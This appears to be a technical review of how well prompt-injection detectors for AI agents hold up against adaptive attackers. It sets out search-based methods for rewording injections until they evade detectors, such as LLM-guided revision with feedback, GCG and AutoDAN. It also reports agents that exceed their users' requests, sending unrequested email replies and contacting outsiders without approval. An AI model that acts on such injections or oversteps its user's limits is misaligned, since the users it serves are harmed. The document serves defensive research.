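Suppose a single try both passes the detector and works on the model with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For example, if the detector misses 10% of an attacker's rewordings and half of those still work, *p* is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The attacker then has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries and 96% within 64.

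| Chance of success per try | Within 20 tries | Within 64 tries | Within 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 39% |

A better detector forces an attacker to spend more time and resources, which may be enough to discourage someone who can make only a few attempts. It protects much less against an attacker who can automate the attempts. Limiting the number of attempts helps, but not if the attacker can download the same detector and test wordings in private.

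Real tries are not independent, because they often resemble one another and a detector that catches one version will probably catch a close paraphrase. Some systems may also resist every version that a particular attacker can think of. Suppose that each try has a 10% chance of success against half of all systems and no chance against the other half. The average is still 5%, but after 64 tries the attacker has succeeded against only about 50% of systems, rather than the 96% given by the formula.

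Assuming a constant chance of success can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from their failures. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates such an attacker with an LLM that reviews the results of earlier attempts before it writes the next one. If, for example, the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each try, the attacker has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in six tries. With a constant 5% chance, it would be 26%.

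A security team that notices a series of failed attempts can lower the attacker's chance of success by blocking the sender or retraining the detector. But the team may not notice the attempts if each one comes from a different account or sits on a different web page.

### An injection that contains no command

The hardest injections to detect read like ordinary information. They state something that, if true, would make an action appropriate, without telling the model to do anything. One example is a false claim that the user has already approved a request.

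In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) created 4,200 pairs of business emails to test this. The emails in each pair were identical except that one contained a claim that the assistant had authority to act, and the other had a neutral clause in its place. Neither email contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

The researchers ran Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on the emails and measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen email with the authority claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Prompt Guard's was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

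The two emails contain different words, so a developer could probably train a classifier to tell them apart by recognising claims of authority. But the classifier would also flag emails in which the claim was true, and these are common in offices.

The authority claim also made little difference to what the assistant did. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B should not have sent any replies, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones. When the user had authorised replies, it correctly sent one in more than 97% of cases. The main problem was that the assistant often ignored the limits of the user's request, with or without the claim.

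Now suppose the legitimate note and the injection are identical, like the message about the moved meeting. If a text-only detector flags this message with probability *q*, it raises a false alarm about the organiser with probability *q* and misses the stranger with probability 1 − *q*. These always add up to 1:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

The detector can reduce one error only by increasing the other, even if it tests the text's effect instead of its wording. For example, the masking test from Lin and colleagues would give both messages the same distribution of scores, because it would mask the same words and measure the same changes in the output.

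Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a more general version of this result for an agent that has to decide whether to act. If an action is appropriate in one situation and harmful in another, and the agent has exactly the same information in both, any policy has at least a 50% chance of making the wrong decision in at least one of them.

The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it doesn't show that every system will face two such situations. The researchers also acknowledge that further verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, a cryptographic signature could confirm the sender's identity, or the assistant could ask the user. But they argue that attackers can always invent new contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. That seems plausible for an agent with broad powers, but less so for one that can perform only a few actions and can check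 them all.

As with the calendar message, the user's request can also help show whether the assistant should act. Detectors can use the request too. Liu and colleagues' detector judges each sentence against it and the surrounding text.

Experiments suggest that seeing earlier legitimate requests helps agents refuse unauthorised ones, though it helps some models more than others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle certain requests from another person, who later asks for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request in 29.9% of cases when it had no record of earlier requests, and in 7.0% when it could see one to ten legitimate ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

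Clear limits from the user helped more. In 100 other scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to contact someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider without approval in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said that external messages needed approval. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

However, people often give assistants vague instructions, and Ma and colleagues found that injections succeed more often when the user lets the content determine what the assistant does. If someone tells an assistant to "deal with whatever comes in", almost any request in the inbox could be part of the task, so the firewall would have to rely on provenance.

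## How well do detectors hold up when attackers adapt to them?

Researchers usually test injection detectors on static attacks, whose wording stays the same whatever the detector does. Three recent evaluations simulated attackers who revise a blocked text and try again. Some detectors that had stopped every static attack let many of the revised ones through. However, the attackers' success rates vary widely with the model, the number of tries and the feedback the attacker receives.

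### Why fixed attacks flatter a detector

AgentDojo includes a ready-made attack template in which only the attacker's goal changes. A classifier trained on similar texts may learn to recognise the template. The attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo would then be close to zero, even if the classifier missed attacks in almost any other wording.

Let *S*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if the text *a* achieves the attacker's goal in test case *c*, and 0 if it fails. A static test uses one text, *a*₀, in all *n* cases:

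static ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *S*(*a*₀, *c*)

An adaptive attacker can try a whole set of texts, *A*, in each case, and needs only one of them to work:

adaptive ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ max *S*(*a*, *c*), where the maximum is over all *a* in *A*

If *A* includes *a*₀, the adaptive ASR can't be lower than the static one. How much higher it is depends on how well the attacker searches, so an adaptive ASR reflects the particular attacker as well as the defence.

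Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that public collections of attacks are so small that developers can easily fit a defence to them. In their experience, defences that report an attack success rate near zero on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

Many defences for image classifiers likewise resisted fixed attacks and then failed when someone designed an attack for them. Ma and colleagues add that a later study broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Developers may not attack their own work as hard as an outsider would.

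Static tests are still common. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), for example, considers only attacks chosen independently of the model under test. In its comparison, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1% for an agent based on the open model Gemma. But the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks while under attack, 42.9% instead of 64.0%, probably because blocking a poisoned document also withholds the information the user needed.

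A low static ASR may also have little to do with the detector. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's template succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Almost any detector tested with that model would therefore appear effective.

### Up to 800 tries, with the detector's score

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. As is usual in computer security, they assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

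One test of detectors used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and an LLM-guided search program that could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario. After each attempt, the program received a record of what the agent had done, the detector's confidence score for the text, and whether the detector had flagged it. A scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

The table shows results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls, faced the same kind of search. The median number of tries excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

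| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The static test was most misleading for MELON and PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor had barely reduced the static attack success rate, so the test gave little reason to trust them.

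PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without a defence. Nasr and colleagues question whether PIGuard would still resist some attacks if the operator tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly contradict the user, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag more harmless text.

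The same search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, and the detectors' effect is harder to see there. With no detector, the static ASR was 0% and the adaptive ASR was 75%. PIGuard reduced the adaptive ASR to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while Prompt Guard 2 left it at 75%. With ProtectAI it was 81%, but the six-point increase over no detector probably means little. It amounts to about five scenarios out of 80, each search depends partly on luck, and the ProtectAI test excluded some goals because the detector had redacted the data the attacker wanted.

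### Defences that rely on a secret

DataSentinel checks whether a test model repeats a secret key. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues required their attacker to write text that got past the detector, by letting the test model repeat the key, and also made the main model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative.

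In this test, the researchers trained an LLM attacker as the test went on. Its training score reflected how close it had come to both evading the detector and getting the main model to perform the attacker's chosen task, so it had access to information from inside the test model. The attacker failed almost every time at first, then improved suddenly. By the end, it evaded the detector in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

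The neutral request that MELON uses in its second run is the part a defender could keep secret. Against an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON still achieved an ASR of 76%, because some of the injected texts happened to trigger the harmful tool call only in the normal run. An attacker with the paper and the code achieved 95%. Keeping the design confidential would therefore have helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

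### A contest with over 500 participants

Nasr and colleagues also invited people to attack agents in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers hid the model's name and didn't say whether a defence was active.

The participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that the search program had also attempted, at least one person succeeded each time, while the program succeeded in 69%. People did better partly because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the program searched only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

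The share of submissions that worked was far smaller. In one challenge with MELON and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% for the same task without MELON. MELON clearly made the attack more laborious. If each submission had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker would need about 173 of them for an even chance of success. A vendor could accurately quote an ASR of 0.4% even though somebody broke the defence.

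Some of these per-submission figures are also strange. With Prompt Guard 2 in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest working text, so anyone who had found one had a reason to keep submitting variations, and participants may have reused attacks that had worked without the detector.

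### Six rounds of revision without any scores

Ma and colleagues gave their simulated attacker much less information. In AutoDojo, the attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask. It plants text and learns only how many times the agent carried out the attacker's goal. An LLM then revises the text for up to six rounds. The researchers consider this realistic because, for example, someone who diverts payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive.

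One round involves more than one try because the agent may read the same planted text while handling several requests, and AutoDojo scores the text on all of them. The banking tests have 16 user tasks, so six rounds could involve up to 96 runs of the agent for each goal, plus the runs that score the starting texts.

AutoDojo's ASR is also harder to raise, because a single text has to work for many requests. Suppose one text works for the first of three requests and another works for the second and third. AutoDojo would choose the second text and record an ASR of 67%. Nasr and colleagues' method would record 100%, because at least one text worked for each request. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with AutoDojo's.

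The main test has 389 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The agent used GPT-4o-mini. The three classifiers scored each sentence of a tool's output and removed any they flagged, while DataFilter rewrote the text. The last four rows of the table show system-level defences, which limit what an agent may do instead of judging whether text is malicious.

| Defence | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
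|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In some rows the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one. The formulas above would rule this out if the attacker could reuse the original text, but Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to return new text so that they could measure how much revision adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the ASR against Prompt Guard 2 is at least 54.2%. The detector had little effect on either attack.

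PIGuard's ASR was 28.0% overall but varied widely between settings. It was 56.3% on the banking tasks, 15.2% on the office chat tasks and 8.6% on the travel tasks, so the overall figure understates the risk for a bank and overstates it for a travel agency.

The model behind the agent matters just as much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to only 4.6% against PIGuard, and from 4.6% to 6.4% against ProtectAI. The increase was larger against DataFilter, from 14.4% to 26.5%.

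### What the filters cost

PIGuard and ProtectAI had the lowest adaptive ASRs of the four filters, but they also removed a lot of material the agent needed. Across the five models Ma and colleagues tested, the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with either filter. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for example, PIGuard cut the completion rate from 89.5% to 45.6%.

The losses were worse on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday life. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence and 25.0% with PIGuard. With ProtectAI it completed only 1.7%, or one task out of 60, which makes the agent so nearly useless that its ASR hardly matters.

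System-level defences did not always preserve usefulness either. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without it. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by only 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo, but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn.

ROPE had the best balance across both sets of tests. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it kept the ASR to 2.9% and the completion rate at 43.3%. Four researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful. The advantage of system-level defences as a group is easier to believe, because rewording a text does not change which actions the agent may take. DRIFT, which uses an LLM to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, was the only one of the four defences whose ASR rose clearly on GPT-4o-mini.

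### Vague requests are harder to protect

Ma and colleagues sorted the users' tasks by how much each request left to outside content. A fully specified request might give a new address and ask the agent to update the user's account. Other requests name the action but leave the details to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file." The most open requests leave even the action to the content, such as "do everything on my to-do list." The table shows AutoDojo's ASR on GPT-4o-mini for each kind of request.

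| Defence | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

The undefended agent was most vulnerable when the user left the action open, and the filters also prevented a smaller share of attacks in that case. ProtectAI prevented 88% of the successful attacks on fully specified requests, but only 42% when the action was open. A filter that looks for intrusive instructions detects fewer of them when almost any request could be part of the task. Progent and DRIFT don't show the same steady rise in successful attacks as requests become more open.

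The figures for the most open requests are uncertain because they come from 24 cases based on only four user tasks. PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 successes out of 24, and even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%. In AgentDyn, which has 114 such cases, the pattern held for coding and shopping but not for everyday tasks. On everyday tasks, the agent followed much the same steps whatever the user had asked, so it read similar amounts of hostile text.

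### Attacks from real websites, revised up to 64 times

Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attack, BrowseSafe-Adapt, that starts with injections from BrowseSafe++. They tested it against seven browser agents, using 1,024 tasks. After each failure, one LLM reviewed the agent's run and the parts of the goal it had not met, and another revised the injection. The attack stopped when it succeeded or reached 64 tries, including the original text.

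These agents had no separate detector, so the results measure the models' own resistance. The three "revised" columns give the success rate after up to 64 tries, first by type of goal and then overall. Some goals needed only a change in the agent's answer, while others needed the agent to change something in an application, such as a file or message.

| Model | Original injection | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change an application | Revised, all goals |
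|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Results on the original injections poorly predicted how the models would rank once the injections were revised. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 initially failed on five and six of 1,024 tasks, respectively. After the revisions, the attacker succeeded on 668 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 977 against Kimi K2.

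Repetition alone can't explain these increases. If each try against GPT-5.5 had a constant 0.49% chance of success, at least one of 64 tries would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.0049)^64 ≈ 27% of the time, or less often if some tasks were harder than others. The actual rate was 65.23%, so the later texts must have been much more effective than the originals.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows the opposite. Attacks succeeded 2.05% of the time on the first try. If tries were independent, that rate would give about 73% after 64 tries, but the attacker reached only 30.66%. For many tasks, apparently none of the attacker's versions worked. It was also much harder to make Sonnet 5 change an application than give a manipulated answer. This difference matters to a company deciding what its agent may do, although a false answer can also cause harm if someone relies on it.

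The results mean that if an attacker can keep revising an injection, a version that gets past the firewall's detector may well work. BrowseSafe-Guard's recall of about 98% on HTML pages covers only the original injections, so it doesn't show whether the detector would stop revised ones.

### Would a real attacker have these advantages?

In the evaluation by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker saw the detector's score after every attempt. Few firewalls would show outsiders that score, so real attacks may be harder. This is less of an obstacle with PIGuard, ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download and run to see the scores, than with Model Armor, which is proprietary.

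AutoDojo also shows that an attacker does not need the detector's scores. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts influenced the agent less effectively. The search ran for only six rounds, however, and with hundreds of tries the attacker might have learned to use the scores better.

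Limiting the number of tries may not help much, because most of AutoDojo's success came early. Against PIGuard, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The search had a head start because it began with the output of earlier attack methods, but a real attacker could do the same. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 20 to 46 tries against the defences in their table above.

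Even 20 tries can be hard for an attacker to make against a particular company. An attacker who sends a hostile email has to wait for an agent to read it, may never learn why it failed, and risks alerting the security team. They can avoid much of this by practising on their own account with the same assistant. But an attack that works there may fail against the company if it has added its own firewall or its staff make different requests.

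Many attackers probably don't adapt their attacks to the detector. The original injections from BrowseSafe++ seldom worked on the seven agents. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A static test that uses real injections can estimate that value reasonably well. An organisation that attackers have a reason to target, such as a bank, needs to look at the adaptive figures instead.

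### When the attack fails

AutoDojo's low ASRs on some models look reassuring. Here are its results with no detector and with PIGuard:

| Model | No detector | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% |

PIGuard's 0.8% ASR with Haiku 4.5 is due more to the model than to the filter, since AutoDojo reached only 1.8% without PIGuard. Quoting 0.8% as PIGuard's ASR would therefore mislead a company that uses a different model. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so its 28.0% may be equally unrepresentative of current agents. None of the three evaluations ran an adaptive attack on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Chen and colleagues tested only with fixed injections.

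A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. Nasr and colleagues therefore note that no such test, including their own, can prove a defence secure. They believe a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

A failed attack search can make a model look safer than it is, as the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show. AutoDojo succeeded against the undefended model in 1.8% of cases, while BrowseSafe-Adapt, which had more feedback and ran a separate search for every task, succeeded in 78.81%. Some of that gap comes from BrowseSafe-Adapt's easier goals, many of which required only a changed answer, whereas AutoDojo required the agent to take an action. But BrowseSafe-Adapt still succeeded in 59.45% of cases where the attacker needed to change something in an application.

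## Can training or combining detectors make them robust?

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in AgentDojo but missed many reworded ones. Developers can train detectors on reworded attacks, give a detector more context, combine it with other detectors, or make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. All of these can lower the attack success rate, usually with more false alarms, but an attacker can still search again for a wording that works.

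### Training on the worst rewording

The simplest method is to train on a fixed list of known attacks, but the detector may not recognise the next attacker's wording. Nasr and colleagues tested this approach using RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds a protective passage to the prompt. Its developers had optimised the passage against earlier attacks and automatically generated ones, but two methods of searching for new attacks still succeeded in 98% and 96% of cases.

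Adversarial training adds a search to the training process. The software repeatedly looks for a rewording that the current detector misses, then adjusts the detector to catch it. Liu and colleagues use this approach in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. If the search always finds the worst rewording, their objective has this simplified form:

min over θ of Σ [(1 − α) × L(θ, *d*) + α × max L(θ, *r*)]

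The sum covers all training documents *d*, and the maximum covers all versions *r* in a set R(*d*).

- θ stands for the detector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, which is high when the detector labels a text wrongly.
- R(*d*) contains every version of *d* in which the injection has different wording but still works.
- "Max" selects the version with the highest loss, which is the one the detector gets most wrong.
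- α sets how much the reworded attacks count. At 0, this is ordinary training.
- "Min" means that training adjusts θ to make the total as small as possible.

Suppose an injection has three working versions, and the detector gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With the usual loss, −ln(score), their losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30. If a fixed list contains only the first two, the average loss is 0.16 and training changes the detector little. The min-max objective uses the largest loss, 2.30, so training concentrates on the version the detector misses.

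Finding this maximum is difficult. In an image, a program can change every pixel slightly and calculate which changes raise the loss. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues point out that a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on a model. They note that GCG, a search method that uses gradients, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to optimise only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries for one attack, or 256 million for 1,000 attacks. The worst wording may change whenever training adjusts the detector, and the search also has to run a model on each rewording to check that it still works.

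Training therefore searches only a smaller set, S, within R(*d*):

max L over S ≤ max L over R(*d*)

A low loss on S doesn't rule out a high loss elsewhere in R(*d*), so the detector may still miss a wording that the search never tried. Using an existing adaptive benchmark as the search doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues expect a detector trained that way to overfit to the benchmark's attacks.

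### Two cheaper searches

Liu and colleagues tried two substitutes for the full search. Their detector, CAD, represents each sentence as 2,048 numbers. One method changes these numbers directly, by up to a quarter of their average size, in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this for each small batch of training data, so it keeps up as the detector changes. But the altered numbers may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

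The other method uses an LLM to write three rewordings of each attack in each of seven styles. The researchers generated these rewordings once, before training, and did not search for the ones CAD was most likely to misclassify. The method is therefore closer to training on a longer fixed list of attacks than to min-max training.

They then tested the trained detectors with AutoDojo, which revised each attack for six rounds against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for the detectors trained on LLM rewordings. "Tasks completed" refers to ordinary tasks without an attack.

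| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo adaptive ASR | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| CAD, α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| CAD, α = 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| CAD, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| CAD, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Adversarial training reduced the success of attacks that the detector had never seen. When attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%, the agent completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks than with ordinary CAD, a tradeoff that Liu and colleagues describe as modest. With the same setting on AgentDyn, the agent could complete about two of 60 tasks.

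The tradeoff between security and task completion also depends on the type of task. With α at 0.01, the method that alters numbers reduced the ASR on office chat tasks from 14.3% to 6.3%. On travel tasks, it reduced the ASR only from 4.3% to 3.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 50.0% to 26.7%. The researchers recommend choosing α separately for each setting.

The two methods had nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, though the LLM rewordings usually did slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that techniques developed for image classifiers may also work for text. But since a fixed set of rewordings did just as well, the search during training may have contributed little. Six rounds of AutoDojo are also a much weaker test than 800 tries with access to the detector's score. Two of the paper's three researchers helped create AutoDojo, so a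 test with someone else's attack would be more convincing.

### Giving the detector the user's request

CAD also takes context into account. Half of its 2,048 numbers represent the sentence alone. The other half measure how the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document together:

φ(request and document) − φ(request and document without the sentence)

Here φ is an encoder that turns text into 1,024 numbers. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's web page. A sentence about delivery times fits both the request and the page, while an instruction to email contract terms to a stranger does not, so the two should change the numbers differently. A small classifier then decides whether to delete the sentence. It can't delete part of a sentence, so when one contains both useful information and an injection, it either deletes both or keeps both.

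On AgentDyn, whose tools and tasks were new to CAD, CAD without adversarial training had an adaptive ASR of 8.6%, compared with 17.8% for PIGuard. The agent also completed more ordinary tasks with CAD (36.7%) than with PIGuard (20.0%). Task completion dropped to 28.3% when Liu and colleagues removed the user's request from CAD's input, and to 16.7% when they removed the surrounding text instead. The adaptive ASR also fell slightly in both cases, so the context mainly helped CAD leave harmless sentences alone.

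These differences are uncertain because AgentDyn has only 60 tasks. Raising CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should make it delete fewer sentences, yet the completion rate fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. This unexplained drop is larger than the drop from removing the user's request.

AlignSentinel, which measures attention to the higher-priority instruction, provides stronger evidence that context helps with fixed attacks. In the benchmark from Jia and colleagues, some user prompts contradict a rule in the system prompt. A text classifier that received only the user's prompt missed 0% to 72% of these, depending on the subject, and had a false-positive rate of up to 25%. AlignSentinel's miss rate and false-positive rate were both at most 1% in every subject. The two detectors used the same training data but also differ in design, so context may not explain the whole gap.

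### Adaptive attacks on attention-based detectors

Jia and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on AlignSentinel. They ran GCG for 50 steps per attack to make the model give a chosen answer while lowering the detector's confidence that the text was an attack. GCG needs the model's gradients, so this attacker had far more access than most outsiders. The ASR in the table is for the model without a detector.

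| Model | FPR | Attacks missed, before → after | ASR without detector, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 0% → 5% | 48% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% → 8% | 41% → 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 0% → 5% | 49% → 19% |

The false-positive rate stayed the same because the attacker doesn't change harmless texts. Jia and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, since attacks evade the detector slightly more often but work on the model much less often.

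Another possible explanation is that the search was weak. The attack was supposed to optimise its effect on the model as well, yet its success rate fell by more than half. It ran for 50 steps, a tenth of the 500 that Nasr and colleagues give for GCG. The formula in the paper would also reward the attacker for *raising* the detector's confidence, the opposite of the stated aim. This is probably a misprint, but if the code has the same error, we can learn little about robustness from the test.

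Qin and colleagues gave the attacker the scores from both of BASIS's probes and attacked each probe with GCG and with AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that produces more fluent text. They used 50 attacks per test, all on one model doing one task, judging whether a text was positive or negative.

The most successful attack used GCG against the probe that predicts whether the model will follow the injection. Without a defence, 45 of the 50 attacks worked. BASIS blocked 33 of these and missed 12, so its recall on working attacks was 73.3% and the remaining ASR was 24%. Against ordinary attacks, its recall was 94.0% and the remaining ASR was 0.6%. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against BASIS (24%) than ordinary attacks did with no defence (10%).

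No attack got through in the other three tests. But zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, and attackers will prefer the method that works. In a separate comparison across six models, BASIS rejected no clean texts, so false alarms seem to be a smaller problem for it than missed attacks, at least on these simple tasks.

### How much does a second detector help?

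BASIS rejects a text only if both of its probes respond, so an attacker needs to evade only one. A firewall that blocks a text when *either* of two detectors flags it is harder to get past, because the attacker has to evade both.

Suppose each detector misses 5% of the rewordings that work on the model. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. In general, the share that both miss is:

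P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The benefit depends on the last term. The table shows the chance that at least one of an attacker's working rewordings gets through, if the tries are independent.

| B's miss rate on attacks that A missed | Both miss | Within 64 tries | Within 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 15% | 71% |
| 20% | 1% | 47% | 99% |
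| 50% | 2.5% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 100% (same errors) | 5% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Two classifiers that learned from the same public attacks may well make the same mistakes, so a developer might combine detectors that work in different ways. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) argues that evading several independent signals at once is harder than evading a better version of one. The paper describes seven techniques from other fields, four of which are now in the open-source detector prompt-shield. One adapts a method for comparing DNA sequences to find reworded versions of known attacks. Another looks for a sudden change in writing style that could indicate a second author.

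Neither the sequence detector nor the style detector is robust alone. The sequence detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after Munirathinam reworded them with the detector's vocabulary in mind. The style detector caught 20 of 20, but it missed all 20 texts that were too short for its statistics. The full set of 34 detectors still blocked all of those short texts.

This last result gives only limited support for combining detectors. The 20 short texts targeted only the style detector, so they don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the whole set. One of the 34 detectors, a semantic classifier, also flagged all 20 by itself, so the others added nothing in this test. Without the classifier, the others caught 14, which shows that some detectors can catch what another misses, at least when the attacker ignores most of them.

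Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, so their results don't show whether a combination would have resisted their attacks. However, their search needs only feedback from the system as a whole, so it could also run against several detectors together. It would then look specifically for texts that all the detectors miss. Combining detectors whose errors seem independent on a random sample of attacks may therefore offer less protection than the table suggests.

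### The added false alarms

A second detector adds false alarms, as does checking a page in several formats. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag between 1% and 2% of them. If errors were independent, 34 detectors with a rate of 0.1% each would together flag 3.3%.

In tests by Munirathinam, the sequence detector's value depended heavily on the data. On one set with many reworded attacks, adding it to 26 pattern-based detectors raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On the 339 harmless NotInject sentences, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. On texts from AgentDojo, adding the detector caught one more attack but caused three more false alarms.

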